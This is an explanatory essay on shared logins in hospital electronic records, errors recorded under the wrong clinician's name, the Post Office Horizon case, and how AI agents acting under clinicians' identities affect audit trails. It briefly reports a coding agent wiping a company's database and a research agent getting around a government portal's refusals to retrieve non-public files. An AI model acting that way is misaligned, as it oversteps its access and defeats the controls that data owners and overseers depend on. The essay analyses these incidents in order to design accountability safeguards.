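For *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records* (2017), Hassidim, Korach and colleagues surveyed Hebrew-speaking medical staff anonymously online between January 2014 and January 2015. They asked whether respondents had ever received a colleague's login details. They did not ask whether respondents had shared their own, because they thought that question would suggest guilt and discourage answers.

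Of the 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said they had received a colleague's credentials, including all 45 residents and 38 of the 66 nurses (57.5%). The 171 people who gave a number had received 4.75 sets on average, and the highest answer was 25.

Hassidim and colleagues also asked why. Two reasons differed sharply by role: having no account despite needing the system for work, and having an account whose permissions didn't cover the work. The table compares students with working staff, and interns (newly qualified doctors) and nurses each with all other respondents.

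| Group | Had no account | Comparison group | Permissions too narrow | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% | 28% | 56% | 25% |
| Interns | 83% | 33% | 69% | 24% |
| Nurses | 10% | 61% | 15% | 45% |

Hassidim and colleagues suggest that nurses run into the limits of their permissions less often than doctors, despite being allowed to do less, because a nurse's duties are a fixed list that an EHR can match fairly closely. If something falls outside the list, the nurse passes it to a doctor. A junior doctor may legally do almost anything in medicine, is often the last person available at night, and has nobody to pass the task to.

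The survey's headline figure is weak evidence about a typical hospital. The survey reached an estimated 2,500 people through the researchers' own colleagues and Facebook groups. Only about 12% responded, and they may have had a special interest in the subject. If none of the others had ever received a colleague's password, the rate among everyone reached would be about 9%, though that extreme is unlikely.

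The word "ever" also means that a senior physician who borrowed a password once as a student counts the same as an intern who uses a colleague's every night. Judging by the published statistics, between 274 and 280 people answered the questions about reasons for sharing, but only 220 had received credentials, so some of the answers were probably opinions about why other people share rather than the respondents' own reasons.

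Even if the survey attracted people who had shared logins, the practice is unlikely to be rare among residents, because all 45 residents in the survey had encountered it. Residents are also the doctors most likely to be on a ward at 2.14 a.m.

### Sessions that stay open

People can use a colleague's login without being given the password if the computer is already logged in or the password is written nearby. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues (2015) interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians through their work and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists. They found passwords on sticky notes in one hospital after another, and whole units that shared one password for a medical device and kept it taped to the device. One vendor gave out stickers for staff to write their usernames and passwords on and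 put on their monitors.

Hospitals try to close abandoned sessions with timeouts. At one hospital, sensors logged people off when they moved away from the computer, and clinicians put Styrofoam cups over the sensors. At another, the most junior member of the team was expected to keep pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard.

Koppel and colleagues cite Heckle, a researcher who in 2011 described clinicians offering their logged-in session to the next person as a "professional courtesy", even during security training. The IT staff there had set up a keyboard shortcut for logging out, but not on every machine, so people who tried to use it sometimes stayed logged in without realising.

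Other sessions stay open because the software doesn't fit the job. At one hospital, nurses who prepared patients for surgery had to record the minute each patient entered the operating room, which was a two-minute walk away. When records were on paper, they added two minutes to the current time and wrote that down before setting off. The new EHR rejected future times, so they stayed logged in, turned off the monitor, and made the entry when they came back. Anyone who switched on the monitor in the meantime could have used the EHR under the nurse's name.

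Koppel and colleagues call such evasions the norm, but they collected examples without counting them. Some came from email discussion lists, where the strangest stories are probably the most likely to circulate. Their study is better evidence of how several people come to use one login than of how often they do. They also argue that nobody could have learned this from computer logs alone. If they are right, a hospital can't rely on its own log to find the problem.

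### What staff will admit to

Researchers who interview staff in person hear much less about login sharing. Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues (2021), in *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, studied the internal medicine department of a Dutch hospital more than two years after it introduced a new EHR. They held 17 interviews and observed six users. They never saw anyone share a login, and most interviewees denied doing it, but five members of the EHR support team said it happened.

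Interviewees said someone might share a login mainly because they had no time or no computer nearby. One physician imagined a colleague being asked by phone whether a patient could have a certain medicine and answering, "Just fix it, I'm busy". Boonstra and colleagues think physicians may have been reluctant to admit to something that breaks hospital policy and could breach patients' confidentiality. The support staff had less reason to hide it, but they may be remembering the few cases that caused trouble.

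Staff in the same department also had a more honest way of coping with these pressures. Two nurses and a physician described doctors giving verbal consent for a drug and entering the order themselves later. The record is wrong until the doctor enters the order, and stays wrong if she forgets, but the order she enters carries the name of the person who decided.

Staff may use each other's logins even when logging in requires a physical card. *A Qualitative Exploration of Workarounds* (Ser, Robertson and Sheikh, 2014) analysed 33 interviews from two London mental health hospitals, recorded in 2009 and 2010. Every user had to log in with a personal smartcard as well as a username. Interviewees acknowledged that staff might still use a computer while a colleague was logged in, although one described this as "totally illegal". They also complained of too few terminals and slow computers, which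 would make it tempting to use a session that was already open.

Differences in method can largely explain why these four studies disagree about how often people share logins. Anonymous surveys make it easier to admit sharing and may attract people who have done it, while face-to-face interviews at work have the opposite effects. Sharing is probably common enough for a hospital to expect some of it on any busy ward. None of the studies measured the proportion of log entries that carry the wrong name, which would be the most useful figure for an investigator.

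### Why a careful person borrows a login

Clinicians share logins for similar reasons from country to country, and carelessness has little to do with it. They have work that can't wait, and their own logins are missing, too limited or too slow.

**Slow provisioning.** Provisioning means creating an account and giving it the right permissions. Hassidim and colleagues report that medical students in Israel may change departments as often as every week, while registration is strict and lengthy. Suppose a new account takes three working days to arrange. A student who moves every five working days would then spend 60% of his time without one, compared with 14% for a resident who moves every month, or about 21 working days. The delay would be a nuisance for the resident, but would make it nearly impossible for the student to do his job under his own name.

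**Access rights that don't match duties**

Koppel and colleagues point out that resident doctors in the US change services every 30 days, so a hospital that limits access by service has to change their permissions each time. A resident may then get a question about a former patient whose chart she can no longer open. Understaffing makes the mismatch worse, because senior doctors hand junior doctors tasks that their accounts don't allow. In some hospitals, nurses sometimes log in as nurses and sometimes as doctors.

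One physician told Koppel and colleagues about a clinic's dictation system that timed out after five minutes and took a minute to get back into. He estimated that he spent almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in. At a minute each, that is around 90 logins, or one every nine minutes. Each login takes time from a patient to keep the log accurate for an investigator who may never need it.

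Each cause tends to put a different wrong name in the log. A student without an account works under the name of whoever lent him a login. Someone whose permissions are too narrow has to borrow an account with broader ones, so the name in the log tends to be that of a more senior person. When a session is left open, the name is that of the last person who used the computer, who may have no connection with the patient. The pharmacist in the potassium case would have the best chance of finding out who acted if the login had been lent for its permissions, because the senior doctor probably knows who asked to use it.

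### Why stricter logins can backfire

Hassidim and colleagues warn that a hospital can make matters worse if it responds to login sharing by demanding more proof of identity. Staff may leave a smartcard for a colleague as they would pass on a password, and a fingerprint check may drive them back to paper forms, which can get lost. These are predictions rather than results of their survey, but the London interviews are consistent with the one about smartcards.

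Koppel and colleagues found that a large city hospital required a doctor's digital thumbprint on every death certificate, but the scanner could read only one doctor's thumbs. That doctor therefore signed all the certificates. Although the scanner correctly identified whose thumb it was, the certificates named the wrong doctor whenever someone else had treated the patient.

They report similar trouble with ordinary login rules. A medical informatics officer complained that forcing people to change passwords regularly made everyone write them down. Another hospital's EHR blocked anyone from logging in while they had a session open elsewhere, and gave no useful information about where that session was. A nurse already gowned for surgery had to take the gown off or shout for a colleague to log her out.

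These studies don't show that stronger authentication does more harm than good. None of them compared login sharing before and after a hospital tightened its rules, and the failures came mostly from checks that were slow, badly placed or broken. A quick check, such as passwordless login, could be both stricter and easier to use. Imprivata (2026), which sells such products, reported in January that 85% of US healthcare IT leaders considered passwordless login very important or critical, but only 7% of organisations had fully introduced it.

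Hassidim and colleagues recommend adding usability to the three traditional aims of information security, which are keeping data confidential, accurate and available. They argue that people evade a system they can't work with. They would also give every role in the EHR an emergency option that grants full rights for one action. When a junior doctor used it, the system would notify a senior physician or the person in charge of data security, who could review the action afterwards.

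The emergency option is attractive because the intern acts under his own name and the hospital learns where its permissions are too narrow. It wouldn't help a student who has no account. It could also become routine on an understaffed ward, and the senior physician might then stop reading the notices.

Boonstra and colleagues want managers to separate harmful workarounds from tolerable ones and make some of the tolerable ones official. Entering an order after verbal consent is a good candidate, but lending a login is a poor one because the lender can't control what happens to the password afterwards.

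A hospital could require its strictest identity check only for the signatures that need it most. If a fingerprint or code takes ten seconds, asking for it at all 90 of that physician's logins would take 15 minutes a day, while asking only when he signed six high-risk orders would take one minute. On the ward, this would stop the nurse from signing the potassium draft in the resident's open session, without making the resident prove her identity every time she looked up a result.

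### How hospitals give agents access

The studies of people's logins would matter less if hospitals gave every agent its own carefully managed account. The most relevant evidence is *The Agentic AI Trust Gap*, a survey that Imprivata published on 15 September 2026. The research firm Vanson Bourne conducted it for Imprivata, questioning 250 US healthcare leaders responsible for identity security or AI strategy. In the survey, 35% of organisations ran clinical agents under a "delegated clinical identity".

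In *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI* (Pennic, 2026), 72% of organisations reported that AI tools or agents were in use without formal IT approval "at least occasionally". Agents were in production at 28% of organisations, and another 44% were testing them. Leaders estimated that 33% of clinical workflows involved agents.

Brinsa reports that another 46% of organisations used a mixture of delegated identity and service accounts in clinical work, and only 16% relied on service accounts alone. So in 81% of organisations, at least some agents worked in a clinician's name. If the hospital takes that name from an ordinary login, any shared password or open session can put the wrong name on an agent's work as well.

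The 72% figure counts a hospital that approved 99 tools and missed one the same as a hospital that approved none. The question covers AI tools as well as agents, so some of the unapproved software may only write text. The figure's closeness to the 73.6% in the Israeli survey, which counted people who had ever received a colleague's login, is a coincidence.

Another reason for caution is that Imprivata has a commercial interest in finding many unmanaged agents. It sells Agentic Identity Management, which keeps a register of approved agents, finds unmanaged ones and gives agents short-lived tokens. Brinsa notes that the survey's methodology page leaves out the fieldwork dates, how the firm recruited people, the response rate, any weighting and the questionnaire.

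Other surveys lend some support to the broad finding, though some of them also come from vendors. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information services to hospitals, found that 40% of the health professionals and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 70% of 151 healthcare leaders had discovered an AI-built tool handling patient data without the IT department's knowledge.

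It is less clear how many hospitals give agents separate identities. TechTarget's *Healthcare embraces AI while facing an identity security gap* describes a survey in which nearly half of healthcare respondents said their organisations register, authenticate and authorise AI identities separately from human ones. That seems hard to reconcile with the 16% in the Imprivata survey that used only service accounts. Both could be true if many hospitals register an agent separately and then let it act in a clinician's name, as delegation requires.

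In the Imprivata survey, 86% of leaders felt able to control and govern what their agents did, but only 17% thought their existing methods for managing identities would work without changes. TechTarget's *Shadow AI prevalent, as 72% of health orgs deploy without IT approval* (2026) adds that 48% considered their approach mostly sufficient but in need of adaptation, 20% wanted dedicated identities for agents within the existing system, and 12% wanted a new class of identity. These are the opinions of people who run the systems, and nobody checked them against a log. The Dutch study suggests that leaders and staff may describe the same hospital differently.

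### Which habits carry over to agents

Slow provisioning is almost the same problem for agents as it is for people. Software can create an agent's account in minutes, but people need time to approve it. In the Imprivata survey, 37% of organisations acknowledged ad hoc or unapproved ways of setting up agents' access, alongside any official ones. An agent the IT department has never heard of is unlikely to have its own account, so it will probably run on the access of whoever installed it, as the Ontario note-taker did. That employee is in much the same position as the Israeli student, with work waiting and no proper account for it.

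This also happens outside hospitals. For *Misplaced Trust*, the password-manager company Dashlane surveyed 3,000 workers and 800 IT and security leaders in the US, the UK and France. It reports that employees give agents access to their work accounts, often without the IT department knowing. Okta, which also sells identity software, published *AI Agents at Work 2026*. In the previous year's edition of the survey behind that report, 91% of organisations used agents, but only 10% had a well-developed strategy for managing identities that don't belong to people.

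Access rights that don't match duties may be a bigger problem for agents than for people. A nurse's duties are fixed, but a ward agent's task depends on the latest message, so no fixed set of permissions will fit it for long. An agent may also react to a refusal by looking for a way around it, as the coding agent that wiped PocketOS's database did. Brinsa describes an OpenAI research agent that was studying medicine spending in Australia in June 2026. When a government statistics portal kept refusing its requests, the agent found another way in, without being told to break in, and retrieved files that weren't public.

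An intern who borrows a password knows that he is breaking a rule and can say so later, which may not be true of an agent. This weakens the case for giving agents the emergency option that Hassidim and colleagues propose for junior staff. That option relies partly on people being reluctant to trigger an alert to their boss, and a program might use it every time it is refused access.

Login time is the cause of shared logins that depends most on human haste, and it largely disappears with agents. An agent can fetch a new token before each action, so a hospital can set expiry times too short for any clinician to tolerate. Bettelheim reports that Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, recommends a "moat of credentials" that lets an agent do one task for a limited time. An agent also won't put a cup over a sensor or leave a session open out of courtesy. But a person still sets up the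 agent and, in a hurry, may paste in her own key because that is the quickest way to get it working.

Agents also remain in the system after their users leave. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a register of agents' identities and a retirement process that cancels an agent's credentials and records the change in the audit log. This would deal with abandoned agents that the hospital knows about. To deal with unapproved agents, the hospital also needs to make approval quick enough that staff use it.

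Before connecting any agents, a hospital can look for borrowed logins by comparing the audit log with the staff rota. It can search for entries made on a ward computer in the name of someone who was off duty, or in one person's name from two wards in the same minute. This would miss the resident's open session, since she was on shift that night, but it would give the hospital a minimum count of borrowed logins. The comparison becomes harder once agents work in clinicians' names. An order at 2.14 a.m. in the name of an attending who is asleep at home may then be normal, but unless the entry also names the agent, it will look the same as an order placed with a borrowed password.

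## What happens when the record names the wrong person

A borrowed login often does no visible harm. If a nurse uses a doctor's open session to order the right drug for the right patient, the patient gets the drug and the wrong name stays in the log. Problems arise when someone later relies on that name to query a dose, send a test result or decide who was at fault.

### Two mistakes in one open session

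Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed US teaching hospital where doctors ordered drugs by computer. Between 2002 and 2004 they interviewed staff, watched them work and surveyed 261 interns and residents. They found 22 ways in which the ordering system made medication errors more likely. In one, a physician ordered drugs at a terminal where the previous physician had not logged out. Patients could then receive drugs they should not have or miss drugs they needed.

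That is a wrong-patient error. In their 2015 paper, Koppel and colleagues explain that the doctors didn't realise the computer was still open for a different patient. The order would presumably also have carried the previous doctor's name, a wrong-clinician error, but neither paper follows this up. The 2005 study lists claimed advantages of computerised ordering over paper, including that it is more likely to identify the prescribing physician, but an open session can cancel that advantage.

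The two errors can happen separately or together. Suppose the resident has left her session open, and a second doctor sits down to order potassium for bed 12.

| Patient on the order | Clinician on the order | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The pharmacist can check the dose with the doctor who chose it |
| Right | Wrong | The pharmacist rings the resident, who knows nothing about the order |
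| Wrong | Right | Another patient may get the potassium, but the pharmacist can reach the doctor who made the mistake |
| Wrong | Wrong | Another patient may get the potassium, and the resident can't explain the order |

The last row is the most dangerous, because the call that might have caught the mistake goes to someone who can't recognise it.

A check may prevent some wrong-patient errors but not others. In *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, Lombardi (2016) describes a Bronx hospital where an alert required clinicians to type the patient's initials and year of birth when placing an order. Near-miss wrong-patient orders became less common, but some errors continued. Some clinicians had several login sessions open at one terminal, switched between patients and completed an order for the wrong one. The alert also left part of the screen visible, so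 a clinician could copy the initials and year from the patient's header without checking that it was the right patient.

Even a perfect version of this check would miss an order recorded under the wrong clinician's name, because someone working in the resident's session can still identify the patient correctly. An equivalent check for clinicians would show whose name will be on the order. The Bronx hospital was considering single sign-on software, which lets a person log in once for several programs. That might reduce the number of open sessions, but it wouldn't stop someone else from using a session that was still open.

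An agent working through an open browser session could make both mistakes at once. If the resident had left the chart for bed 14 on the screen and the agent didn't check the header, it would order potassium for bed 14 in her name. An agent that calls the EHR through an API has to specify the patient in each call, so a chart left on a screen doesn't affect which patient it orders for. It could still pick the wrong patient if someone's message was ambiguous.

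### Why nobody knows how often it happens

Researchers can estimate the number of wrong-patient orders from hospital records. *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012), an article from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, describes a study that searched four hospitals' records for orders that a clinician entered, cancelled within ten minutes, and then entered for a different patient within another ten minutes. The researchers estimated that the four hospitals had 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or about 14 a day.

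There seems to be no comparable published rate for orders entered under another clinician's login. The 2005 study by Koppel and colleagues gives survey figures for only 10 of its 22 risks, and terminals left open are not among those 10. On a related problem, 55% of the interns and residents reported that the system's displays had made it difficult to tell which patient they were ordering for, and 23% had this difficulty at least a few times a week.

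The search for cancelled orders can't fill the gap, because it depends on the login being right. It looks for the same clinician cancelling an order and entering it again. If one doctor cancelled an order and a colleague then used the same session to order the same drug for another patient, the search would count two sensible decisions as one mistake. If a doctor cancelled a wrong-patient order in a colleague's session and re-entered it under her own login, the search would miss the mistake.

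Wrong-clinician orders are also harder to notice than wrong-patient orders. A doctor who sees the wrong patient's name on an order has an urgent reason to cancel it. When only the clinician's name is wrong, nobody needs to cancel the order, and the error may stay in the record permanently.

Agents could make part of the counting easier. A hospital could compare an agent's log with its EHR and count how many of the agent's orders are recorded under a clinician's name. To count those under the wrong clinician's name, the hospital would also need to know who made each request.

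### The cancer screens that went to the laboratory

The clearest evidence that a wrong name can affect care comes from a veterans' hospital in Houston. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated what happened there after a test for hidden blood in the stool came back positive. This result can be a sign of bowel cancer, and the usual next step is a colonoscopy. In earlier work at the hospital, 40% of the electronic alerts about positive results had no documented response from a clinician after two weeks, although all the patients were eligible for a colonoscopy.

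The researchers interviewed 11 people in the clinics, laboratory, IT department and management, and tracked 490 alerts between May 2008 and March 2009. They found that a sensible workaround had combined with a wrong software setting:

1. A clinic gave the patient a card for collecting a stool sample at home. Many patients never returned the card, so nobody ordered the test until the laboratory received it.
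2. The laboratory staff then entered the order. Unless someone had written the doctor's name on the card, they couldn't easily tell who had requested the test.
3. To complete the order, they entered a member of the laboratory staff as the "ordering" provider.
4. If the result was positive, the EHR sent an alert to that person. It was also supposed to send one to the patient's primary care doctor, whoever had ordered the test.
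5. Because of the wrong setting, the primary care doctor got no alert when the laboratory had stood in as the orderer.

The laboratory worker was therefore the only person to receive the alert, and did not know that the doctor hadn't received it. Singh and colleagues could not determine when or how the setting had gone wrong.

They counted any documented response within 30 days, such as a referral or a note that the patient shouldn't have a colonoscopy, as timely follow-up. They published the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of alerts.

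| Period | Name on the order | Alerts | Without timely follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | Laboratory stand-in | 117 | 35 (29.9%) |
| Before the fix | Anyone else | 243 | 11 (4.5%) |
| After the fix | Laboratory stand-in | 55 | 3 (5.4%) |
| After the fix | Anyone else | 75 | 5 (6.6%) |

If the laboratory's alerts had gone unanswered only as often as the other alerts did before the fix, there would have been about 5 lapses among the 117 instead of 35. Assuming each alert was for a different patient, about 30 people probably went without a timely response because their doctor never got the result.

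Singh and colleagues found no delayed cancer diagnosis or related harm among the patients, but the study itself may have helped prevent harm. A physician checked each chart about three weeks after the alert, and if there was no sign of follow-up, an investigator phoned the clinician. Earlier research suggested that, without such checks, doctors would never have followed up many of these results. At this hospital, 10% to 15% of patients with a positive test had some form of colon disease, including cancer, so about four or five of the 35 patients would be expected to have it.

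The hospital fixed this on 28 November 2008 by adding code that linked patients to their primary care doctor for tests that someone else had ordered. The failure rate for the laboratory's alerts fell at once and stayed low for the next four months. The rate for other alerts didn't improve, so a general improvement in handling alerts is unlikely to explain the drop.

The fix did not correct the name on the order, but a wrong name no longer stopped results from reaching the doctor. Laboratory staff were listed as the orderer for 117 of 360 tests (33%) before the fix and 55 of 130 (42%) afterwards. Singh and colleagues also suggest requiring clinicians to order all of these tests through the computer, which would correct the name as well.

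The "ordered by" field recorded who had ordered the test and determined who would get the result. A hospital can separate these two functions, and it will probably need to if agents order tests. For example, after the potassium for bed 12 was given, a doctor would normally want a repeat blood test. If the agent ordered that test too, and the EHR sent the result only to the recorded orderer, where the result went would depend on the agent's identity.

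| Design | Likely name on the repeat test | Who would get the result |
|---|---|---|
| The user's login | The resident, whose session was open | The resident, who doesn't know about the test |
| The agent's own account | The agent | The agent, and perhaps nobody else |
| Delegation | The attending, with the agent as actor | The attending, who may be asleep |
| A signature | The doctor who signed the order | That doctor, even if her shift has ended |

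An agent with its own account would be in much the same position as the laboratory worker in Houston. Its one advantage is that it could read the result within seconds and page a doctor, but someone would have to set it up to do that. A safer rule would be to send every result from an agent's orders to the doctor on duty for that patient, whatever name is on the order.

### When the right name goes out of date

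The person named on a test order may no longer be the right one when the result arrives. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) examined 88 internal investigations at US veterans' hospitals and clinics between 2013 and 2018. Each concerned a delayed diagnosis in which health IT had played some part. Fifty-five of the diagnoses were cancers. The delay was six months or more in half of the 69 cases with enough information to calculate it.

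In 18 of the 88 cases, staff were absent without adequate cover. One hospital sent imaging results to a resident who had finished the rotation and left. Biopsy results addressed to another clinician arrived while she was on maternity leave. Nobody received either set of results. An investigator looking only at the orders might have found nothing wrong, because the named clinicians may well have requested the tests.

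Eleven cases involved unclear responsibility for following up. In one, a dermatologist who had reviewed a patient's case electronically told the primary care doctor that the patient should come to the clinic. Neither doctor ordered the visit, because local practice varied and it was unclear whose job it was. In another, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received a biopsy result, and neither took appropriate action.

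The Houston fix worked by adding a second recipient. This guards against a wrong name, but the biopsy case suggests that each recipient may assume the other will deal with the result. In Houston the benefit seems to have far outweighed this risk, since only three of the laboratory's 55 alerts lacked timely follow-up after the fix. A hospital can reduce the risk by marking one recipient as responsible and the other as receiving a copy.

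Extra recipients also mean more alerts for people who already have too many. Twenty of the 88 cases involved an overload of notifications or other information. One clinician covering for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result.

These numbers don't show how common the problems are. Staff reported the cases voluntarily, there was no comparison group, and one case could fall into several categories. Powell and colleagues also caution that local investigators may have stopped once they found a human error, without looking for faults in the system's design.

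An agent acting under an out-of-date name could cause many failures quickly. Suppose a resident authorises an agent to order routine blood tests for her patients, then moves to another hospital. If her authorisation stays valid for another week and the agent orders ten tests a day, 70 results could go to an inbox that nobody reads. A person covering for her might notice that she had left, but an agent would keep using her name unless the hospital withdrew the authorisation or the software checked the rota.

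Delegation could also recreate the biopsy case. If both the attending and the ward agent receive a potassium result, the attending may reasonably assume the agent is dealing with it, because it was instructed to. But the agent may be set up only to record the result and wait for a doctor.

In six of the veterans' cases, notifications disappeared once someone opened them, and clinicians who were interrupted lost track of the results. An agent that opened every notification under a clinician's login to write her a summary might clear them all before she had seen any. The log would then show her account opening results she had never read.

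### Entries that looked like the subpostmaster's own

A wrong name can also put an innocent person under suspicion. Koppel and colleagues mention a hospital technician who used a physician's PIN to create fake reports for patients. A hospital that relied on its log would have questioned the physician first.

The best-documented case of software making it possible to blame the wrong person comes from the UK Post Office. In 2000 the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office attributed the shortfall to carelessness, fault or crime, and courts convicted some subpostmasters. A large group of subpostmasters sued the Post Office, arguing that Horizon was unreliable.

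In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court ruling on how Horizon worked, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu, which ran the system, could insert transactions into a branch's accounts from outside. In the original version, used until 2010, a program called Riposte added a counter number, time and user ID to each transaction. If Fujitsu inserted a transaction at a counter where the subpostmaster was logged in, Riposte attached the subpostmaster's ID, and Fraser found that it would look "as though the SPM [subpostmaster] had been responsible". If nobody was logged in, the ID was blank.

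Fujitsu's staff could mark these insertions by using a counter number that didn't exist in the branch, such as 11 for a correction to counter 1. They could also add a reference that was visible in the central audit trail but not to the subpostmaster. But a Fujitsu witness accepted that staff could use a real counter's number, which would make the transaction appear to have come from the branch. Fujitsu disclosed this only in January and February 2019, shortly before the trial began. Its witness, who held a senior position on the Horizon contract, said he hadn't known about it before.

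Fraser found that Horizon allowed remote insertions, but he did not decide whether one had caused any particular claimant's shortfall, and he left the individual claims for later. He also found that software bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts many times, so an insertion is only one possible explanation for a given shortfall. The case is therefore strong evidence that a subpostmaster's ID on an entry did not prove who had made it, but it provides little evidence of how often entries carried the wrong person's ID.

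Fujitsu's records of its own staff's access could not settle the matter either. Before 2009, Fujitsu had no logs of what its most powerful users did. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when those users logged on and off. A permission called APPSUP let its holder do almost anything in the later version of Horizon. Fujitsu's documents reserved it for temporary use in exceptional circumstances, but the whole support team had it for years. Staff used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019.

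The experts on both sides agreed that Fujitsu needed remote access to support the system. Fujitsu could have had that access and still given every change its own unmistakable label that both the company and the branch could see.

A correction from 2007 shows why the branch needed to know about changes to its accounts. A fault created a sale of $1,000 in foreign currency with no matching payment. Fujitsu inserted an opposite transaction to cancel it, with the Post Office's agreement. A Fujitsu employee wrote that the branch was unaware of the problem and that "it's best that the branch is not advised". The branch's accounts then showed a loss of $1,000. Another entry in Fujitsu's records described this as a genuine loss at the branch, unrelated to the correction. Fraser called that statement "simply insupportable".

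### No way to say "that wasn't me"

A subpostmaster who thought an entry was wrong could not record a dispute in Horizon, because the designers had deliberately left out a button for this. To keep trading, the subpostmaster had to complete a statement based on Horizon's figures at the end of each accounting period. Subpostmasters had to pay in any shortfall of less than £150 immediately, but could ask for time to pay a larger one. Disputes went through a telephone helpline separate from Horizon, so they did not appear in the accounts. Fraser held that nobody could criticise subpostmasters for "accepting" a figure when they had no choice.

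Subpostmasters also had little evidence of their own. They could see their branch's transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60, and could print them on long till rolls. Only the central audit data showed which keys someone had pressed in the branch. The Post Office had to request that data from Fujitsu, which charged for such requests.

Even Fujitsu's fault reports could assign blame wrongly. In 2010 a subpostmaster was transferring £4,000 between two parts of the branch's stock when the system crashed, leaving the accounts £4,000 short. At one point, a Fujitsu employee recorded the defect's cause as "General – User". Fraser found nothing to suggest that the user had caused it.

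Riposte's way of adding a user ID closely resembles what happens when an AI agent works in someone's open session, although none of this involved an agent. The agent's log could clear the resident of the potassium order, but the vendor might hold that log, as Fujitsu held the audit data. If the vendor deleted its logs after 60 days and the hospital began an inquiry after 90, the evidence would be gone.

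The vendor's engineers could cause the same confusion. When an agent's task fails halfway, an engineer may rerun it or repair the entry by hand. If the engineer did so with the resident's token, the log would include neither the engineer nor the agent. Engineers therefore need separate accounts too, and clinicians need to be able to see any change an engineer made in their name.

The comparison has limits. The Post Office expected subpostmasters to make up missing money, but a resident doesn't ordinarily pay for a drug error out of her own pocket. A hospital also has other evidence, such as the staff rota and the memories of colleagues who were on the ward, although the rota wouldn't clear the resident.

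Hospitals could avoid some of the Post Office's mistakes fairly cheaply. An EHR could show each clinician the orders placed in her name since her last shift, with a button to mark any she didn't recognise. The mark should appear beside the order, so that a pharmacist or investigator sees the dispute along with the name. The hospital should also keep the agent's logs for as long as it might hold someone responsible for an entry, and let an accused clinician see them.

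### Putting the right name back

Hospitals already have procedures for correcting a login error once someone admits to it. AHIMA's *Documenting in Medical Record Under Incorrect User Login* is a sample policy from the American Health Information Management Association, the professional body for people who manage health records. It works like this:

1. Someone identifies the error and fills in a verification form.
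2. The records department reviews it and informs human resources and the relevant manager.
3. Both users and the manager sign the form to acknowledge the error.
4. The person who really made the entries sits down with the records staff and adds a standard statement to them. It gives the patient, the date, the start and end times, the name on the entries and the name of the person who wrote them.
5. The records staff scan the form into the legal section of the patient's record.

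The policy calls for a comment next to each affected entry. This is better than silently replacing one name with another, because a later reader can see both the original name and the correction. Requiring both signatures also stops the resident from shifting an entry to the nurse without the nurse's knowledge, and stops anyone from doing to either of them what Fujitsu did to the branch in 2007.

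The procedure depends on someone admitting what they did, though. After the records department has contacted human resources, a nurse who used the resident's session has to sign a form that also goes to her manager. Staff at the Dutch hospital were already reluctant to tell researchers about shared logins, so probably many errors are never reported. A hospital that wants accurate records may do better to treat prompt corrections as routine and discipline only people who hide what they did.

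The sample policy covers written documentation and doesn't mention orders. A comment in the chart is not enough to correct an order. If the potassium order carried the resident's name by mistake, the repeat blood test might too, and its result would still go to her after the records staff had added their statement. The hospital would also have to redirect any outstanding results and tell the pharmacy whom to call. The hospital in Houston corrected the routing but not the name, and this one could easily do the reverse.

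An agent can't sign a statement that it made an entry, so a person has to sign for it. The agent's owner is the obvious choice, but he wouldn't have seen the agent make the entry and could vouch for it only by checking the agent's log.

The start and end times are a bigger problem. They work well when one person leaves and another sits down, because every entry between those times belongs to the second person. But an agent using the resident's token could be placing orders while she was writing notes in the same chart. A statement that the agent had made every entry between 2.10 and 2.20 would then wrongly attribute her notes to the agent. The hospital would need to match entries to the agent's log and correct them one by one.

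An agent may also leave far more entries to correct. If it had made 200 entries under the wrong login before anyone noticed, and each took two minutes to check and correct, the work would take nearly seven hours. Software could add the comments in bulk, but a person should check a sample and examine every order for a high-risk drug.

The original line in the audit log should stay as it is, because it accurately records which account the EHR accepted. The correction can be a new entry that refers back to it:

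```
02:14 | user: resident | action: create order | item: potassium, IV
      | patient: bed 12
09:30 | correction to: 02:14 order | placed by: ward-agent
      | confirmed by: resident, agent's owner
      | results now go to: doctor on duty
      | requested by: not established
```

The resident can confirm that she didn't place the order, and the owner can confirm from the agent's log that the agent did. To complete the last line, the hospital has to find out whether the agent acted on the nurse's message or on the attending's instruction from the morning before.

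## Can an agent serving many people tell whose request it is carrying out?

The hospital can complete the "requested by" line only if its records connect the potassium order to a specific message. A valid token doesn't make that connection, because the agent may have used the attending's token to do what the nurse asked. When ten people write to one agent, the system has to track who sent each request until the order reaches the chart, and language models do this unreliably.

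### Everyone's messages in one text

Each time a language model runs, it receives one long text, which developers divide into sections for their own instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. Most training conversations have only one user, so the text has only one kind of user section. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The models' interfaces offered no separate section for each person, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into the single user section, labelled with the senders' names.

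On the ward, the text given to the model might include the attending's morning instruction, the resident's evening question, the nurse's 2.11 a.m. message, notes from the agent's memory and the latest laboratory report. The messaging program identifies the account that sent each message, but in the model's input the only sign of the sender is the word "attending" or "nurse" beside some of the sentences. If the nurse writes that the attending wants the potassium given now, the word "attending" appears again, this time because the nurse typed it. She may be right, since nurses often relay doctors' instructions. But the model receives her report and a message from the attending's own account alike as text, although her report is weaker evidence of what the attending wants.

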